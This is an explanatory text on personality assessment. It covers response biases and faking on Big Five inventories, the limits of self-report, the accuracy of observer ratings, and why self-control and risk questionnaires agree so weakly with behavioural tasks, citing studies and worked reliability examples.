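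Researchers can use reverse-keyed items to detect the habit of agreeing with statements, and they can also correct for it. One way is to average a person's raw answers to equal numbers of opposite items, which should give 3 on a five-point scale, and subtract any excess from every answer. But few items are exact opposites. Ana gave a 4 both to "is outgoing, sociable" and to "is sometimes shy, introverted", and both may be true. Her four raw answers average 3.5, so the correction would treat her as slightly too ready to agree and take half a point off each. Her total on this balanced scale would stay the same, but on a scale with only normally keyed items, her score would fall by half a point, perhaps wrongly.

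Social desirability bias mostly affects the judgment and answering steps. Psychologists distinguish self-deception, in which people believe their flattering answers, from impression management, in which they don't. They try to detect both with statements that hardly anyone could truthfully endorse, such as "I always know why I like things" and "I have never dropped litter on the street". Someone who claims many such virtues is presumably exaggerating elsewhere too, so researchers can statistically adjust their other scores downwards. But some people really have never dropped litter, and they are probably conscientious. Lowering their scores removes some of the real differences the inventory is supposed to measure.

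Deliberate faking is easiest to study when people have something to gain. McGee and McGee (2023), in *Whoever You Want Me to Be*, paid 474 Canadian students a flat $7 to complete a questionnaire that included a 100-item Big Five inventory. About a week later, the students read a job advertisement and took the inventory again, along with an intelligence test. Nobody told them to fake, but the member of each group of four who best suited the job won $25. One version of the advertisement asked for an outgoing, assertive person, another asked for a reserved one, and a third gave few clues about the personality wanted.

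Most average scores moved about one standard deviation in the flattering direction. Extraversion scores rose even when the job called for an introvert, though by less. Some students exaggerated much more than others, so the students' ranking changed too. Among students who saw the advertisement for an outgoing person, extraversion scores with and without the incentive correlated at .38. Without an incentive, extraversion scores correlated at .94 over a week in a separate group of 45 students, and at .83 over a month in an earlier study.

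An employer who used the incentivized scores to reject the less extraverted half of these applicants would have rejected 51 of the 84 students who scored in the lower half when they had no reason to fake. Rejecting half at random would have removed 42. With the incentive, extraversion scores also partly reflected intelligence. Among students with the same earlier scores, those who were one standard deviation higher on the intelligence test scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on extraversion when the job called for an extravert and 0.19 lower when it called for an introvert. Brighter students were apparently better at working out which answers suited the advertised job.

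Job applicants may fake less than students competing for $25, since they could end up in a job that doesn't suit them. A meta-analysis by Hu and Connelly (2021), which McGee and McGee cite, found correlations of .56 to .65 between high-stakes and low-stakes scores. These are higher than .38 but still well below the correlation for an ordinary retest.

The scales for catching exaggerators were little help in the experiment. Neither self-deception nor impression management predicted the students' incentivized extraversion after controlling for their earlier scores, so adjusting for either scale would not have recovered the honest ranking. The threat of a check worked better. The 2020 version of *Whoever You Want Me to Be* includes another 168 students, who saw the advertisement for an outgoing person but learned there was a 50% chance that eight of their answers would be compared with those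 from the first session. Anyone whose answers had moved too far would lose the bonus. Correlations between the two sessions ranged from .59 to .78 across the Big Five, compared with .30 to .55 without the threat. But the check requires answers that people gave before they had a reason to fake, and employers rarely have these.

### What people cannot report, and what their answers predict

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against self-knowledge in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often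 have no access to the causes of their behaviour and explain it with a plausible theory, much the same one that an onlooker would offer.

This is a serious problem for questions about why people do things, but most items in a Big Five inventory are not of that kind. Ana may be right that she falls silent in meetings even if she is quite wrong about why. Likewise, the shoppers knew which stockings they had picked. The argument does apply to items about motives, and to any attempt to learn how people answer inventories by asking them. Ana's impression of whether she used episodes or a summary can't settle which she used.

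One way to test whether self-reports contain more than plausible guesses is to see whether they predict important life events. *The Power of Personality* (Roberts and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies that had followed people over time. Low conscientiousness correlated with earlier death at about .09, compared with .02 for low socioeconomic status and .06 for low intelligence. For divorce, the correlations were about .17 for neuroticism, −.18 for agreeableness and −.13 for conscientiousness. These correlations are small, but the fair comparison is with those for status and intelligence. Some of the studies used ratings by parents or teachers instead of self-reports.

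Christopher Soto's *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019) used self-reports to retest 78 published links between Big Five traits and outcomes such as relationship satisfaction and volunteering, with a median sample of about 1,500 people. It found a significant result in the expected direction in 87% of the attempts. The effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals, so a published correlation of .20 would shrink to about .15. That is a good record for psychology, but most of the outcomes were also self-reported. People who like to look good may claim both to be conscientious and to do well at work, which would produce a correlation even if the two were unrelated.

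*Personality Psychology and Economics* finds that personality measures predict many outcomes as well as measures of cognitive ability do, even after controlling for family background. They predict job performance less well, with correlations between 0 and about .15 for the Big Five in the meta-analyses that McGee and McGee cite.

Self-reports contain information about people's lives, though less than their fluency might suggest. A self-report can also predict an outcome without being accurate, because a belief can have effects of its own. For example, someone who wrongly thinks she is bad with people may avoid jobs that involve them. Comparing self-reports with friends' ratings and with behaviour in set tasks tests their accuracy more directly.

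### People without a clear view of themselves

Personality inventories give everyone a score, including people who have little idea what they are like. Psychologists use the term self-concept clarity for how definite, consistent and stable a person's beliefs about herself are. Jennifer Campbell and colleagues (1996) measured it with twelve statements, one of which says that the respondent's beliefs about herself often conflict. This scale is also a self-report, so it is accurate only if people who don't know themselves well are aware that they don't.

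Campbell's earlier experiments, in *Self-Esteem and Clarity of the Self-Concept* (1990), give some support to that assumption, because they looked at how people answered. Students with low self-esteem, which goes with low clarity, rated their traits less confidently and less extremely than other students. Their ratings also changed more over two months, and they contradicted themselves more often when marking opposite adjectives as "me" or "not me". Some of these answers may be honest, since a person whose behaviour varies a lot between settings has good reason to hesitate.

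Brain damage can also cause this kind of uncertainty. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) studied S.G., who lost his memory of the past after his brain was starved of oxygen. Unlike D.B., he became less certain about his own traits. Healthy people remembered words better after judging whether the words described them, but S.G. no longer did.

If clarity varies, a single reliability figure for an inventory is an average over people whose answers differ considerably in quality. In the earlier example, a true variance of 0.64 and an error variance of 0.16 gave a reliability of .80. Suppose half the group has a clear self-view and an error variance of 0.08, and the other half has an unclear one and an error variance of 0.24. The average error variance is still 0.16 and reliability for the whole group is still .80, but it is .89 in the clear half and .73 in the unclear half. Because low clarity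 and neuroticism tend to go together, the unclear half will probably also include more people high in neuroticism. The inventory would then be least dependable for many of the people whose neuroticism a clinician most wants to measure.

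## How observers judge personality

A friend can rate Ana even if Ana has no clear view of herself, but the friend needs evidence from what Ana says and does. The psychologist David Funder described this process in his Realistic Accuracy Model (1995). He assumes that traits are real attributes of people, so a judgment of someone's personality can be right or wrong. According to *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), an accurate judgment requires all four of the model's steps: relevance, availability, detection and utilization.

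### From a trait to a rating

Suppose Ana is an anxious person, and a psychologist asks her colleague Ben to rate how anxious she is. First, her anxiety has to affect her behaviour (relevance). For example, she checks her slides six times before a presentation, and her voice shakes when she starts to speak. If she worried without any outward sign, Ben would have no evidence for his rating.

Ben also has to be at the presentation (availability). If he works in another building and only meets Ana at lunch, he will miss it. He then has to notice her shaking voice (detection), which he won't do if he is reading his email. Finally, he has to interpret it correctly (utilization). He might decide that she has a cold or didn't prepare, and so misjudge her personality.

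Ben will probably give a rating even if one of the steps fails. He may base it on how anxious people usually are, or on how much he likes Ana, and no one will be able to tell this from the number he circles.

Small losses at each step also compound. If the steps formed a simple chain of four links, each a correlation of .8, Ben's judgment would correlate with the trait at only .8⁴, or about .41.

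People seem to be reasonably good at recognising which behaviours reveal personality. Funder and Sneed had pairs of strangers watch videotapes of people and describe each person's personality. Other participants rated how much each of 62 behaviours reveals about each of the Big Five. These ratings predicted which behaviours the strangers relied on. They also closely matched how strongly the behaviours correlated with personality descriptions from people who knew the person on the tape.

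Even a skilled judge can learn little about someone who reveals nothing. In a study of 380 people in W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, people differed about five times as much in how easy they were to judge as in how well they judged others. *Reassessing the good judge of personality* (2019) found, in four large samples, that good judges were more accurate when the person they judged was easy to judge. The model predicts this, because skill only helps judges notice and interpret the clues a person gives.

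### What friends see and Ana doesn't

W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* points out that Ana has to go through the same steps to know herself. She has some advantages over Ben, since she is always present to observe herself and feels her anxiety even when she hides it. But she also cares about the answer, and she may overlook a trait because it is always there, which W. W. Norton calls the fish-and-water effect.

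Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person*, used the self-other knowledge asymmetry model to predict who should judge which traits best, based on each trait's observability and evaluativeness. Observability is how clearly a trait shows in behaviour, and it is high for talkativeness and low for worrying. Evaluativeness is how desirable or undesirable people consider a trait, and it is high for intelligence. People should judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to observe, because others lack the information. Others should do better on highly evaluative traits, because people have more at stake when they judge themselves.

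Vazire tested this on 165 volunteers, who rated themselves on 40 traits. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each of them. To find out whose ratings were accurate, Vazire used behavioural tests, which Washington University in St. Louis describes in *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010). The volunteers took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, which showed who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, while stern-looking experimenters filmed them in a cramped room.

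The volunteers themselves were the best judges of traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, while their friends were better at judging traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. The volunteers, their friends and the strangers judged extraversion about equally well.

In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire explains that people's ratings of their own intelligence had almost no relationship to reality, as some overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. Inflated self-views don't explain the inaccuracy, because those close to them often gave even more positive ratings and still rated the smartest people highest.

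The study's sample of 165 is not large enough to reliably detect small differences between judges. At that size, an observed correlation of .30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .15 to .43. Two minutes of public speaking also captures only a small part of a person's anxiety.

Later tests have supported the model only in part. In *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, Beer and Vazire (2017) recorded 87 people over two days of ordinary life and found modest effects. In *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018) gave ability tests to 448 teenagers. Among the 14-year-olds, only peers could judge verbal intelligence with any accuracy, as the model predicts. But both the teenagers and their peers had some insight into the teenagers' creativity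 and numerical ability, so people can judge at least some of their own desirable abilities.

Traits that are both hidden and evaluative, such as insecurity, are hard to judge because the person may not want to see them and most other people can't. In a discussion published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire suggests that someone very close, such as a spouse, is probably the best judge of these traits.

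### How much observers agree

Connelly and Ones combined 263 samples, in which observers rated more than 44,000 people in total. The table gives their average correlations for a single observer, before correction for measurement error.

| Trait | Two friends | Friend and self | Two strangers | Stranger and self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .30 | .12 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .38 | .28 | .13 |
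| Extraversion | .46 | .40 | .40 | .22 |
| Agreeableness | .34 | .29 | .27 | .09 |
| Neuroticism | .38 | .33 | .23 | .08 |

Across all kinds of observer, correlations between observer ratings and self-ratings ranged from .29 for agreeableness to .41 for extraversion. Ratings from two observers of the same kind correlated at .32 to .43. These correlations are low for two measures of the same trait. Two people's ratings of someone's job performance or abilities usually correlate at .52 to .85.

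Extraversion is the easiest trait for a stranger to judge, as expected for a trait that is easy to observe. Strangers' ratings of neuroticism barely predict people's self-ratings, but spouses' ratings correlate with self-ratings at .43. People presumably show their spouses worries that they hide from others.

Spending a lot of time with someone isn't enough to judge their personality well. Work colleagues see each other all week, yet their ratings correlated with self-ratings at only .14 for neuroticism and .24 for extraversion, not much better than strangers' ratings. Connelly and Ones conclude that closeness matters more than time spent together, but living together may have some of the same effect as closeness. In a study they cite of roommates who were strangers when they moved in, the roommates' ratings after two weeks agreed with self-ratings about as well as colleagues' ratings do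 for every trait except conscientiousness. By week 15, they agreed about as well as friends' or relatives' ratings, whether or not the roommates got on well.

Observers seem to disagree about agreeableness because they interpret the available clues differently. Ben, for example, may find Ana disagreeable mainly because he and Ana don't get along. Connelly and Ones estimated how well self-ratings would correlate with the average rating from an unlimited number of observers, which removes each observer's individual misreadings. The estimate for agreeableness was .71, close to the .72 to .82 for the other traits. It would probably have been clearly lower if observers disagreed because people hide their nastier behaviour, as they might for such a highly evaluative trait.

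### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging ratings from several observers reduces the effect of each observer's quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of observers needed for a given reliability. Two friends' ratings of extraversion correlate at about .45, so the average of five friends' ratings has a reliability of .80. If observers' ratings of a trait correlate at .30, ten observers are needed to reach about the same reliability.

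Averaging works because observers' quirks bias their ratings in different directions. One quirk is a general tendency to see other people in a good or bad light. Wood, Harms and Vazire, in *Perceiver Effects as Projective Tests*, found that a single factor could summarize how people differ in their descriptions of others across many traits. Someone who tends to see others as kind will also tend to see them as capable. If Ben is generous and another colleague is harsh, the average of their ratings will be closer to the truth than either rating.

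But averaging does nothing about an error that all the observers make. Suppose everyone assumes that people who wear glasses are conscientious, and that this is false. In a single rating of conscientiousness, let the trait itself account for 30% of the variance, the belief about glasses for 15%, and the rater's own quirks for the remaining 55%. Two raters have the trait and the stereotype in common, so they correlate at .45. Averaging *k* raters divides the quirks' share by *k* and leaves the rest alone:

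$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.30 + 0.15}{0.30 + 0.15 + 0.55/k}$$

$$r_{\text{trait}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.15 + 0.55/k}}$$

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average | Its correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .45 | .55 |
| 5 | .80 | .73 |
| 50 | .98 | .81 |

With more raters, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with the trait never rises above .82. Someone who looked only at the reliability would think the fifty raters had measured conscientiousness almost perfectly. Reliability also overstates accuracy when zookeepers have all heard the same stories about a chimpanzee, or when machine judges have learned from similar text.

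A halo effect occurs when a general impression of someone affects the ratings of separate traits. The error can be specific to one rater or shared by all of them. If Ben thinks well of Ana because she once did him a favour, averaging his ratings with other people's will reduce the error, but averaging won't help if everyone thinks well of her because she is beautiful.

Connelly and Ones found a possible shared halo in ratings of students. Observers' ratings of extraversion correlated .32 with academic achievement, while students' own ratings hardly predicted it. The strongest correlations came from school principals, referees and interviewers. Friends' and classmates' ratings predicted achievement much less well, and some of the correlations were negative. Connelly and Ones suggest that a student who is lively with the principal is often ambitious, so principals may be rating something closer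 to conscientiousness.

For a few traits, a shared opinion can't really be a bias. According to W. W. Norton, charm exists only in other people's reactions, so if everyone finds Ana charming, she is charming.

### Whether observers only share assumptions

A sceptic could say that most agreement between observers comes from shared stereotypes, such as those about people who wear glasses, and from friends talking to each other. If Ana's friends have decided together that she is scatterbrained, their ratings will match whether or not she is.

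In the table from Connelly and Ones, two strangers' ratings of a person's neuroticism correlate at .23, but a stranger's rating correlates with the person's own at only .08. This difference could be partly because the strangers watched the same few minutes of behaviour, but stereotypes probably contribute too. Among friends the difference is much smaller, and for conscientiousness it disappears.

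In an experiment by Melinda Blackman and Funder, strangers watched between one and six five-minute tapes of a person in conversation and then described that person. Agreement among these judges was .24 after five minutes of tape and .26 after thirty, which is not a significant difference. Their agreement with people's descriptions of themselves rose significantly, from .21 to .27. Blackman and Funder explain that the judges first agreed with each other because they shared stereotypes, and later because they had seen what the person was like. The improvement in agreement with self-descriptions is small, but it would be hard to explain by stereotypes alone.

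Gossip can't explain all of the agreement either. Connelly and Ones cite evidence that observers who know someone well from different settings agree about that person, even when they knew them at quite different times. But Ana may have told both her school friends and her colleagues that she is a worrier, in which case they would agree with each other, and with her, only because they were repeating her self-report.

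Predictions of performance help to rule this out. If observers only repeated what people say about themselves, their ratings shouldn't predict anything better than self-ratings do. These are the correlations between conscientiousness and performance in Connelly and Ones, corrected for error in the measures of performance but not in the personality ratings:

| Outcome | Self-rating | One observer's rating | Both combined |
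|---|---|---|---|
| Academic achievement | .18 or .25 | .41 | .41 or .42 |
| Job performance | .20 | .29 | .31 |

Self-ratings have two values for academic achievement because the values come from two earlier reviews. In both rows, one observer's rating predicts performance better than the person's own, and adding the self-rating barely improves the prediction.

There is much less evidence on observer ratings than on self-ratings. For job performance, observer ratings were studied in seven samples with 1,190 people, compared with 239 samples and 48,100 people for self-ratings. The observers were also mostly colleagues, who see how people behave at work in particular. Connelly and Ones left out cases in which the same supervisor rated both personality and performance, but colleagues may still have heard what the supervisor thought. In one study they cite, of 97 people, ratings by friends from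 outside work also predicted job performance considerably better than self-ratings did.

Observers' advantage probably doesn't extend to feelings. Connelly and Ones mention two studies in which self-ratings predicted people's daily records of their emotions better than observers' ratings did. People kept those records themselves, however, so the self-ratings had the advantage of being compared with other self-reports. The two studies fit Vazire's result for anxiety.

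## Behavioural measures, and why they agree so little with self-report

Researchers who distrust both Ana's view of herself and her friends' impressions can measure what she does. They can set her a task in a laboratory, record her daily life, or ask her several times a day what she has just been doing. The last method is still a self-report, but psychologists often use it as a record of behaviour because it relies so little on her memory.

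### What researchers count

Many laboratory tasks are meant to measure self-control, the capacity to put a long-term goal ahead of an impulse. Here are some common ones:

| Task | What the person does | What the researcher counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Names the ink colour of words such as "red" printed in green | Extra time when word and ink conflict |
| Flanker | Reports which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it | Extra time when the others point the opposite way |
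| Go/no-go | Presses a key for most letters but not for one of them | Presses at the wrong letter |
| Delayed reward | Chooses between a small reward now and a larger one later | Choices to wait |
| Balloon | Pumps up a simulated balloon, earning more with each pump but losing everything if it bursts | Pumps |
| Cold pressor | Holds a hand in ice water | Seconds |
| Taste test | Rates sweets and raw vegetables for a supposed market study | Grams eaten |

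Everyone faces the same situation in a behavioural task, so the scores don't depend on who met more temptation that week. But they reflect more than self-control, because how long a person keeps a hand in ice water depends partly on how much it hurts, and someone who isn't trying to eat less has no reason to resist the sweets on offer.

In *Do behavioral measures of self-control assess construct-level variance?*, Dreves, Blackhart and McBee (2020) tried to avoid the problem with food by offering students research credit, which they presumably all wanted. At the end of a session worth three credits, students could leave at once, stay half an hour for another half credit, or stay an hour for another full credit. About 55% left and 35% stayed the hour. The researchers had told everyone to keep three hours free so that other appointments wouldn't affect the choice. But a student with strong self-control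 could still reasonably leave if she didn't need the credit.

Recordings of daily life capture behaviour that no experimenter arranged. The electronically activated recorder, which produced Ana's word count, can also pick up laughter or arguments, and she doesn't have to remember or interpret any of it. But it records only sound, so if she is silent at dinner, a listener can't tell from the clip whether she is shy or enjoying someone else's story. Because it records clips at intervals, it can also miss a ten-minute argument.

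With repeated reports, Ana's phone prompts her several times a day to rate things like how talkative she has been in the past half hour. Unlike the recorder, this method can cover her feelings. She also only has to judge the past half hour, not her whole life. But her standard for what counts as talkative affects every answer, so averaging a hundred reports won't remove its influence.

### Single acts and long-run averages

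In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, which started a dispute that lasted more than two decades. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, critics of traits argued that correlations between personality scores and behaviour, or between a person's behaviour in two situations, seldom exceeded .30, a limit they later raised to .40. They concluded that situations matter more than personality and that people see far more consistency in each other than there is.

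Defenders of traits replied that a correlation of .40 isn't small. W. W. Norton translates it into predictions that are right 70% of the time, although the rule of thumb for continuous scores gives about 63%. Situations turned out to have effects of similar size. When Funder and Ozer put some classic experiments on the same scale in 1983, the number of bystanders correlated with helping at −.38, and the closeness of an authority figure with obedience at .36. A later review found an average situational effect of only .21 in social psychology. These figures depend on how strong a situation each experimenter created, so they can't show whether people or situations matter more in general. But anyone who dismisses traits because of a correlation of .40 would have to dismiss those experiments too.

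Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a trait should be expected to predict a person's behaviour added up over many occasions, rather than on a single one. Whether Ana speaks up in Tuesday's meeting depends on the topic, how she slept and who else is there. Many of these influences differ from one occasion to the next, so they tend to cancel out in the total.

The gain can be large. Suppose that how much people talk on one occasion correlates at only .15 with how much they talk on any other, and that a questionnaire correlates at .20 with their talking on a single occasion. The Spearman-Brown formula treats occasions like items in a test and gives the reliability of the total. The questionnaire's correlation with the total rises as well:

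| Occasions added up | Reliability of the total | Correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 | .20 |
| 10 | .64 | .41 |
| 20 | .78 | .46 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .52 |

In this example, the questionnaire seems nearly useless for predicting behaviour in one meeting but predicts the total over a month of meetings reasonably well. The correlation never exceeds .52, because adding meetings averages out chance differences between them but doesn't correct errors in the questionnaire. The total also doesn't help a colleague who needs to know what Ana will do on Tuesday. Epstein's reply therefore leaves Mischel's limit in place for single acts, but most people who call Ana talkative aren't predicting what she will do in one particular meeting.

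William Fleeson used repeated self-reports to study both single moments and averages over time. Wennerhold and Friese describe his findings for traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness in *Why Self-Report Measures of Self-Control and Inhibition Tasks Do Not Substantially Correlate*. People varied a great deal from moment to moment, so a moderately conscientious person often acted very conscientiously and often quite carelessly. Yet each person's average was very similar from one week to the next. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a whole distribution of momentary states with a stable centre. Some of that stability may come from how people use the rating scale, since they rated themselves each time.

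People's behaviour can also have a stable centre while depending strongly on the situation. Almost everyone talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, as W. W. Norton points out, but the most talkative person at the party will probably be the most talkative in the queue. Traits concern how people rank relative to one another, and that ranking is more stable for some behaviours than for others. How loudly people talk is fairly consistent across situations, while attempts to impress someone depend more on who is watching.

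### Questionnaires and tasks compared

Agreement between laboratory tasks and questionnaires is close to zero. Because a task usually samples one occasion, Epstein's argument suggests that agreement should be modest, but not this low.

Duckworth and Kern (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures*, combined 282 samples with 33,564 participants. The average correlation between measures of self-control was .27, but this includes pairs of questionnaires, which agree fairly well with each other. Dreves and colleagues cite the meta-analysis's averages by type of measure. Self-reports correlated at .10 with executive function tasks, such as Stroop and go/no-go, and at .15 with delayed-reward tasks. Executive function tasks correlated with one another at only .15.

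Even a correlation of .10 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a relationship. Wennerhold and Friese cite five later studies, with more than 2,600 people in total, that found essentially no relationship between scores on a standard self-control questionnaire and performance on the Stroop and flanker tasks.

Ratings by people who know the participants well agree with behavioural tasks little better than self-reports do, so people's failure to recognise or admit that they lack self-control does not seem to be the main reason for the low agreement. In Duckworth and Kern's data, go/no-go errors correlated at .11 with self-reports and .15 with reports by others, usually parents or teachers. For the Stroop task the figures were .12 and .09. Self-ratings and observer ratings of a trait agree more closely with each other, typically correlating at .3 to .4.

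As with self-control, behavioural measures of risk-taking agree little with self-report. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, spent a day testing each of 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin on 39 measures of their willingness to take risks. Some were questionnaires about attitudes, such as how willing people are to take risks when driving. Others were reports of how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The rest were tasks, most of them played for real money. The table gives average correlations after controlling for age, sex and study centre. Where a row and column have the same name, the figure is the average correlation between different measures of that kind.

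| | Attitudes | Reported frequency | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | .20 | | |
| Reported frequency | .13 | .18 | |
| Tasks | .06 | .03 | .08 |

The tasks hardly agreed even with each other. When the researchers ranked everyone on each task and averaged the ranks, the result looked almost like an average of random rankings. The questionnaires and reported frequencies shared a general factor, but it explained little or none of the variation in the tasks. In a subsample of 109 people, scores on this factor correlated at .85 with scores six months later.

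This pattern is weaker evidence for questionnaires than it seems. The researchers measured smoking and gambling by asking participants about them, so part of the correlation may come from using self-report for both personality and behaviour.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, found the same gap in a much larger dataset, which covered 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. Attitude measures correlated with one another at .41 on average and tasks at .20, but measures of different kinds correlated at about .1 or lower. Tasks nearly always concern money, while questionnaires also cover health, work and leisure. Measures of the same domain did generally agree better, but a gap remained when only financial measures were compared.

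### Why a task that works on everyone ranks people poorly

Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, offer two explanations. The first is that many tasks have low reliability. This is surprising for a task like the Stroop, because its effect is among the most dependable in psychology. One large project repeated the task in many laboratories and found the effect every time.

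But an experimenter and a personality psychologist want opposite things from a task. The experimenter wants to show that conflicting words slow people down, which is easiest if they slow everyone down by about the same amount. Differences between people only blur the average. The personality psychologist has nothing except those differences to work with. A task that slowed every person by exactly 60 milliseconds would be a perfect experiment and would say nothing about who has more self-control. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, named the problem and measured it by testing two groups of students twice, about three weeks apart:

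| Measure | Reliability, first group | Reliability, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, extra time | .60 | .66 |
| Flanker, extra time | .40 | .57 |
| Go/no-go, wrong presses | .76 | .76 |
| Stop-signal, time needed to stop | .36 | .49 |
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | .70 to .87 | .73 to .89 |

In the stop-signal task, people press a key for each shape they see but must hold back if they hear a tone. Each group had only about 50 people, so the figures are rough. The flanker value of .40, for example, is compatible with anything from .12 to .61.

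The flanker task had low reliability because people's true scores differed little, not because the task was imprecise. The typical error in a person's score was only 15 milliseconds. With that error, a reliability of .40 implies that true scores varied by only about 12 milliseconds, if we ignore changes in the group's average between sessions. If they had varied by 30 milliseconds, the same error would have given a reliability of .80.

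Average response times on the easy trials, where all the arrows pointed the same way, had a larger error (24 milliseconds), but their reliability was .74 because some people are much faster than others. The flanker score is the time on hard trials minus the time on easy ones. Subtracting removes each person's general speed, as intended, but it also removes most of the differences between people and leaves the errors in both times.

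Researchers can fix some of this unreliability. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows, using several days of data from more than 250 people, that reliability rises with the number of trials, although some tasks may need more than one session to measure a stable trait. Redesigning the task can be quicker than adding trials. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions that push people to process the conflicting information, two of which gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials.

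### What correcting for error repairs

If unreliability were the main reason for the gap, Spearman's correction should close most of it. But if we assume a reliability of .80 for the questionnaire and .60 for the task, the correction raises the correlation between self-reports and executive tasks only from .10 to .14. For the true correlation to be .50, the task would need a reliability of about .05, far below anything in the table from Hedge and colleagues.

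The risk measures lead to the same conclusion. In the study by Frey and colleagues, scores six months apart correlated on average at .68 for attitude questionnaires and .46 for tasks. Correcting for these reliabilities raises the correlation between questionnaires and tasks from .06 to about .11. The researchers also corrected each pair of measures separately, and the gap persisted. Some correlations became implausibly large, because dividing by a very low reliability magnifies chance as well as any real relationship.

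Bagaïni and colleagues estimate a much lower reliability for risk tasks (.25) than for attitude questionnaires (.61). Correcting for this unreliability would raise a correlation of .10 to .26, which is still low for two measures of one trait. They also found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Whether two measures were of the same kind, and whether they concerned the same part of life, accounted for much more.

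Correction can still greatly raise the correlation between two tasks. In Hedge and colleagues' data, it raised the correlation between go/no-go errors and stopping time from .52 to .90, so these two tasks may rank people on nearly the same thing. The correlation between Stroop and flanker times rose only from .14 to .25. After correction, people who were slow to stop tended to make more errors on the flanker task but lose less time on it. This pattern looks more like a choice between speed and accuracy than a lack of self-control.

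Perhaps no single trait underlies the tasks. Dreves and colleagues distinguish a trait, which causes scores on several measures, from an index, which adds them up. Socioeconomic status is an index because income and education both count towards it, but it doesn't cause either. If self-control is also an index, resisting sweets and ignoring a misleading word could both be part of it without being correlated. "Self-control" would then be a useful label for a collection of skills, but no single task could measure the whole collection.

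### Doing one's best and acting as usual

The second explanation from Dang and colleagues is that tasks and questionnaires involve different processes. A self-control questionnaire measures how people typically behave. A Stroop task measures something closer to their maximum performance, because the experimenter tells them to be as fast and accurate as they can, and they usually try. Someone who can concentrate for ten minutes while a psychologist watches may still spend most working days on his phone.

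Research on empathy separates the two explanations more clearly, because some empathy tests are reliable enough to rule out unreliability as the cause. Dang and colleagues cite a study of people high in "dark" traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. These people gave themselves much lower ratings for empathy than other participants gave themselves, but they did no worse on a reliable test of recognizing what others feel. They apparently could empathize but usually didn't. Both measures can be right in such a case, and averaging them would hide the difference between what a person can do and what they usually do.

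Wennerhold and Friese accept this distinction but note that typical and maximum performance are moderately correlated, so it can't fully explain the weak agreement. They offer two more explanations. The first is Epstein's point that a questionnaire answer sums up many occasions, whereas a task samples one. The second is that a task involves a particular kind of impulse, and suppressing the urge to read a word aloud may have little to do with resisting chocolate or holding back an insult. When researchers extract a common factor from several inhibition tasks, each task typically loads only .3 to .5 on it.

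None of these reasons alone would reduce a correlation to .10, but together they could. Suppose that a task has a loading of .40 on people's general ability to inhibit impulses, that this ability correlates at .40 with how much they typically inhibit them, and that a questionnaire with a reliability of .80 measures this typical level with no other error. If these links form a simple chain, the expected correlation between task and questionnaire is .40 × .40 × √.80, or about .14. The low correlations are therefore not strong evidence that people misjudge their own self-control.

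Typical behaviour is probably also what matters for most of life. Almost anyone can choose an apple over a chocolate bar once, but health depends on what people choose most days. *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* found almost no relation between 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks completed by 522 people. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, from the same research group, reports that the questionnaires predicted real-world outcomes better than the tasks did.

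Those results could again be biased towards questionnaires if people also reported the outcomes themselves. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* gives some reassurance, because it found that questionnaires predicted behavioural and school outcomes better than a task did in French schools serving low-income families. Teachers' ratings did best, although researchers had expected them to be the worst measure. Teachers see their pupils' typical behaviour every day, but they may also know their pupils' marks, which could influence the ratings.

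Tasks may be more useful for following changes within one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people did a go/no-go task repeatedly during ordinary days. Changes in a person's performance predicted how much that person snacked in the following hour, but people who performed worse overall did not snack more. Such momentary changes are still hard to relate to self-reports. In *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations*, changes in Stroop performance correlated with momentary self-reports at .10 or less in absolute value, and most of the other correlations between tasks and self-reports were not significant.

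### Matching the question to the act

A questionnaire can also predict a single act well if it asks about that act. Wennerhold and Friese cite the correspondence principle, which Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein proposed in 1977 for attitudes. An attitude should predict behaviour best when the measures of both specify the same action, target, context and time. To predict whether Ana will question the budget at Tuesday's team meeting, a researcher could ask her whether she intends to do so, a question that specifies all four. The item "I am talkative" matches the action only loosely and leaves out the target, context and time.

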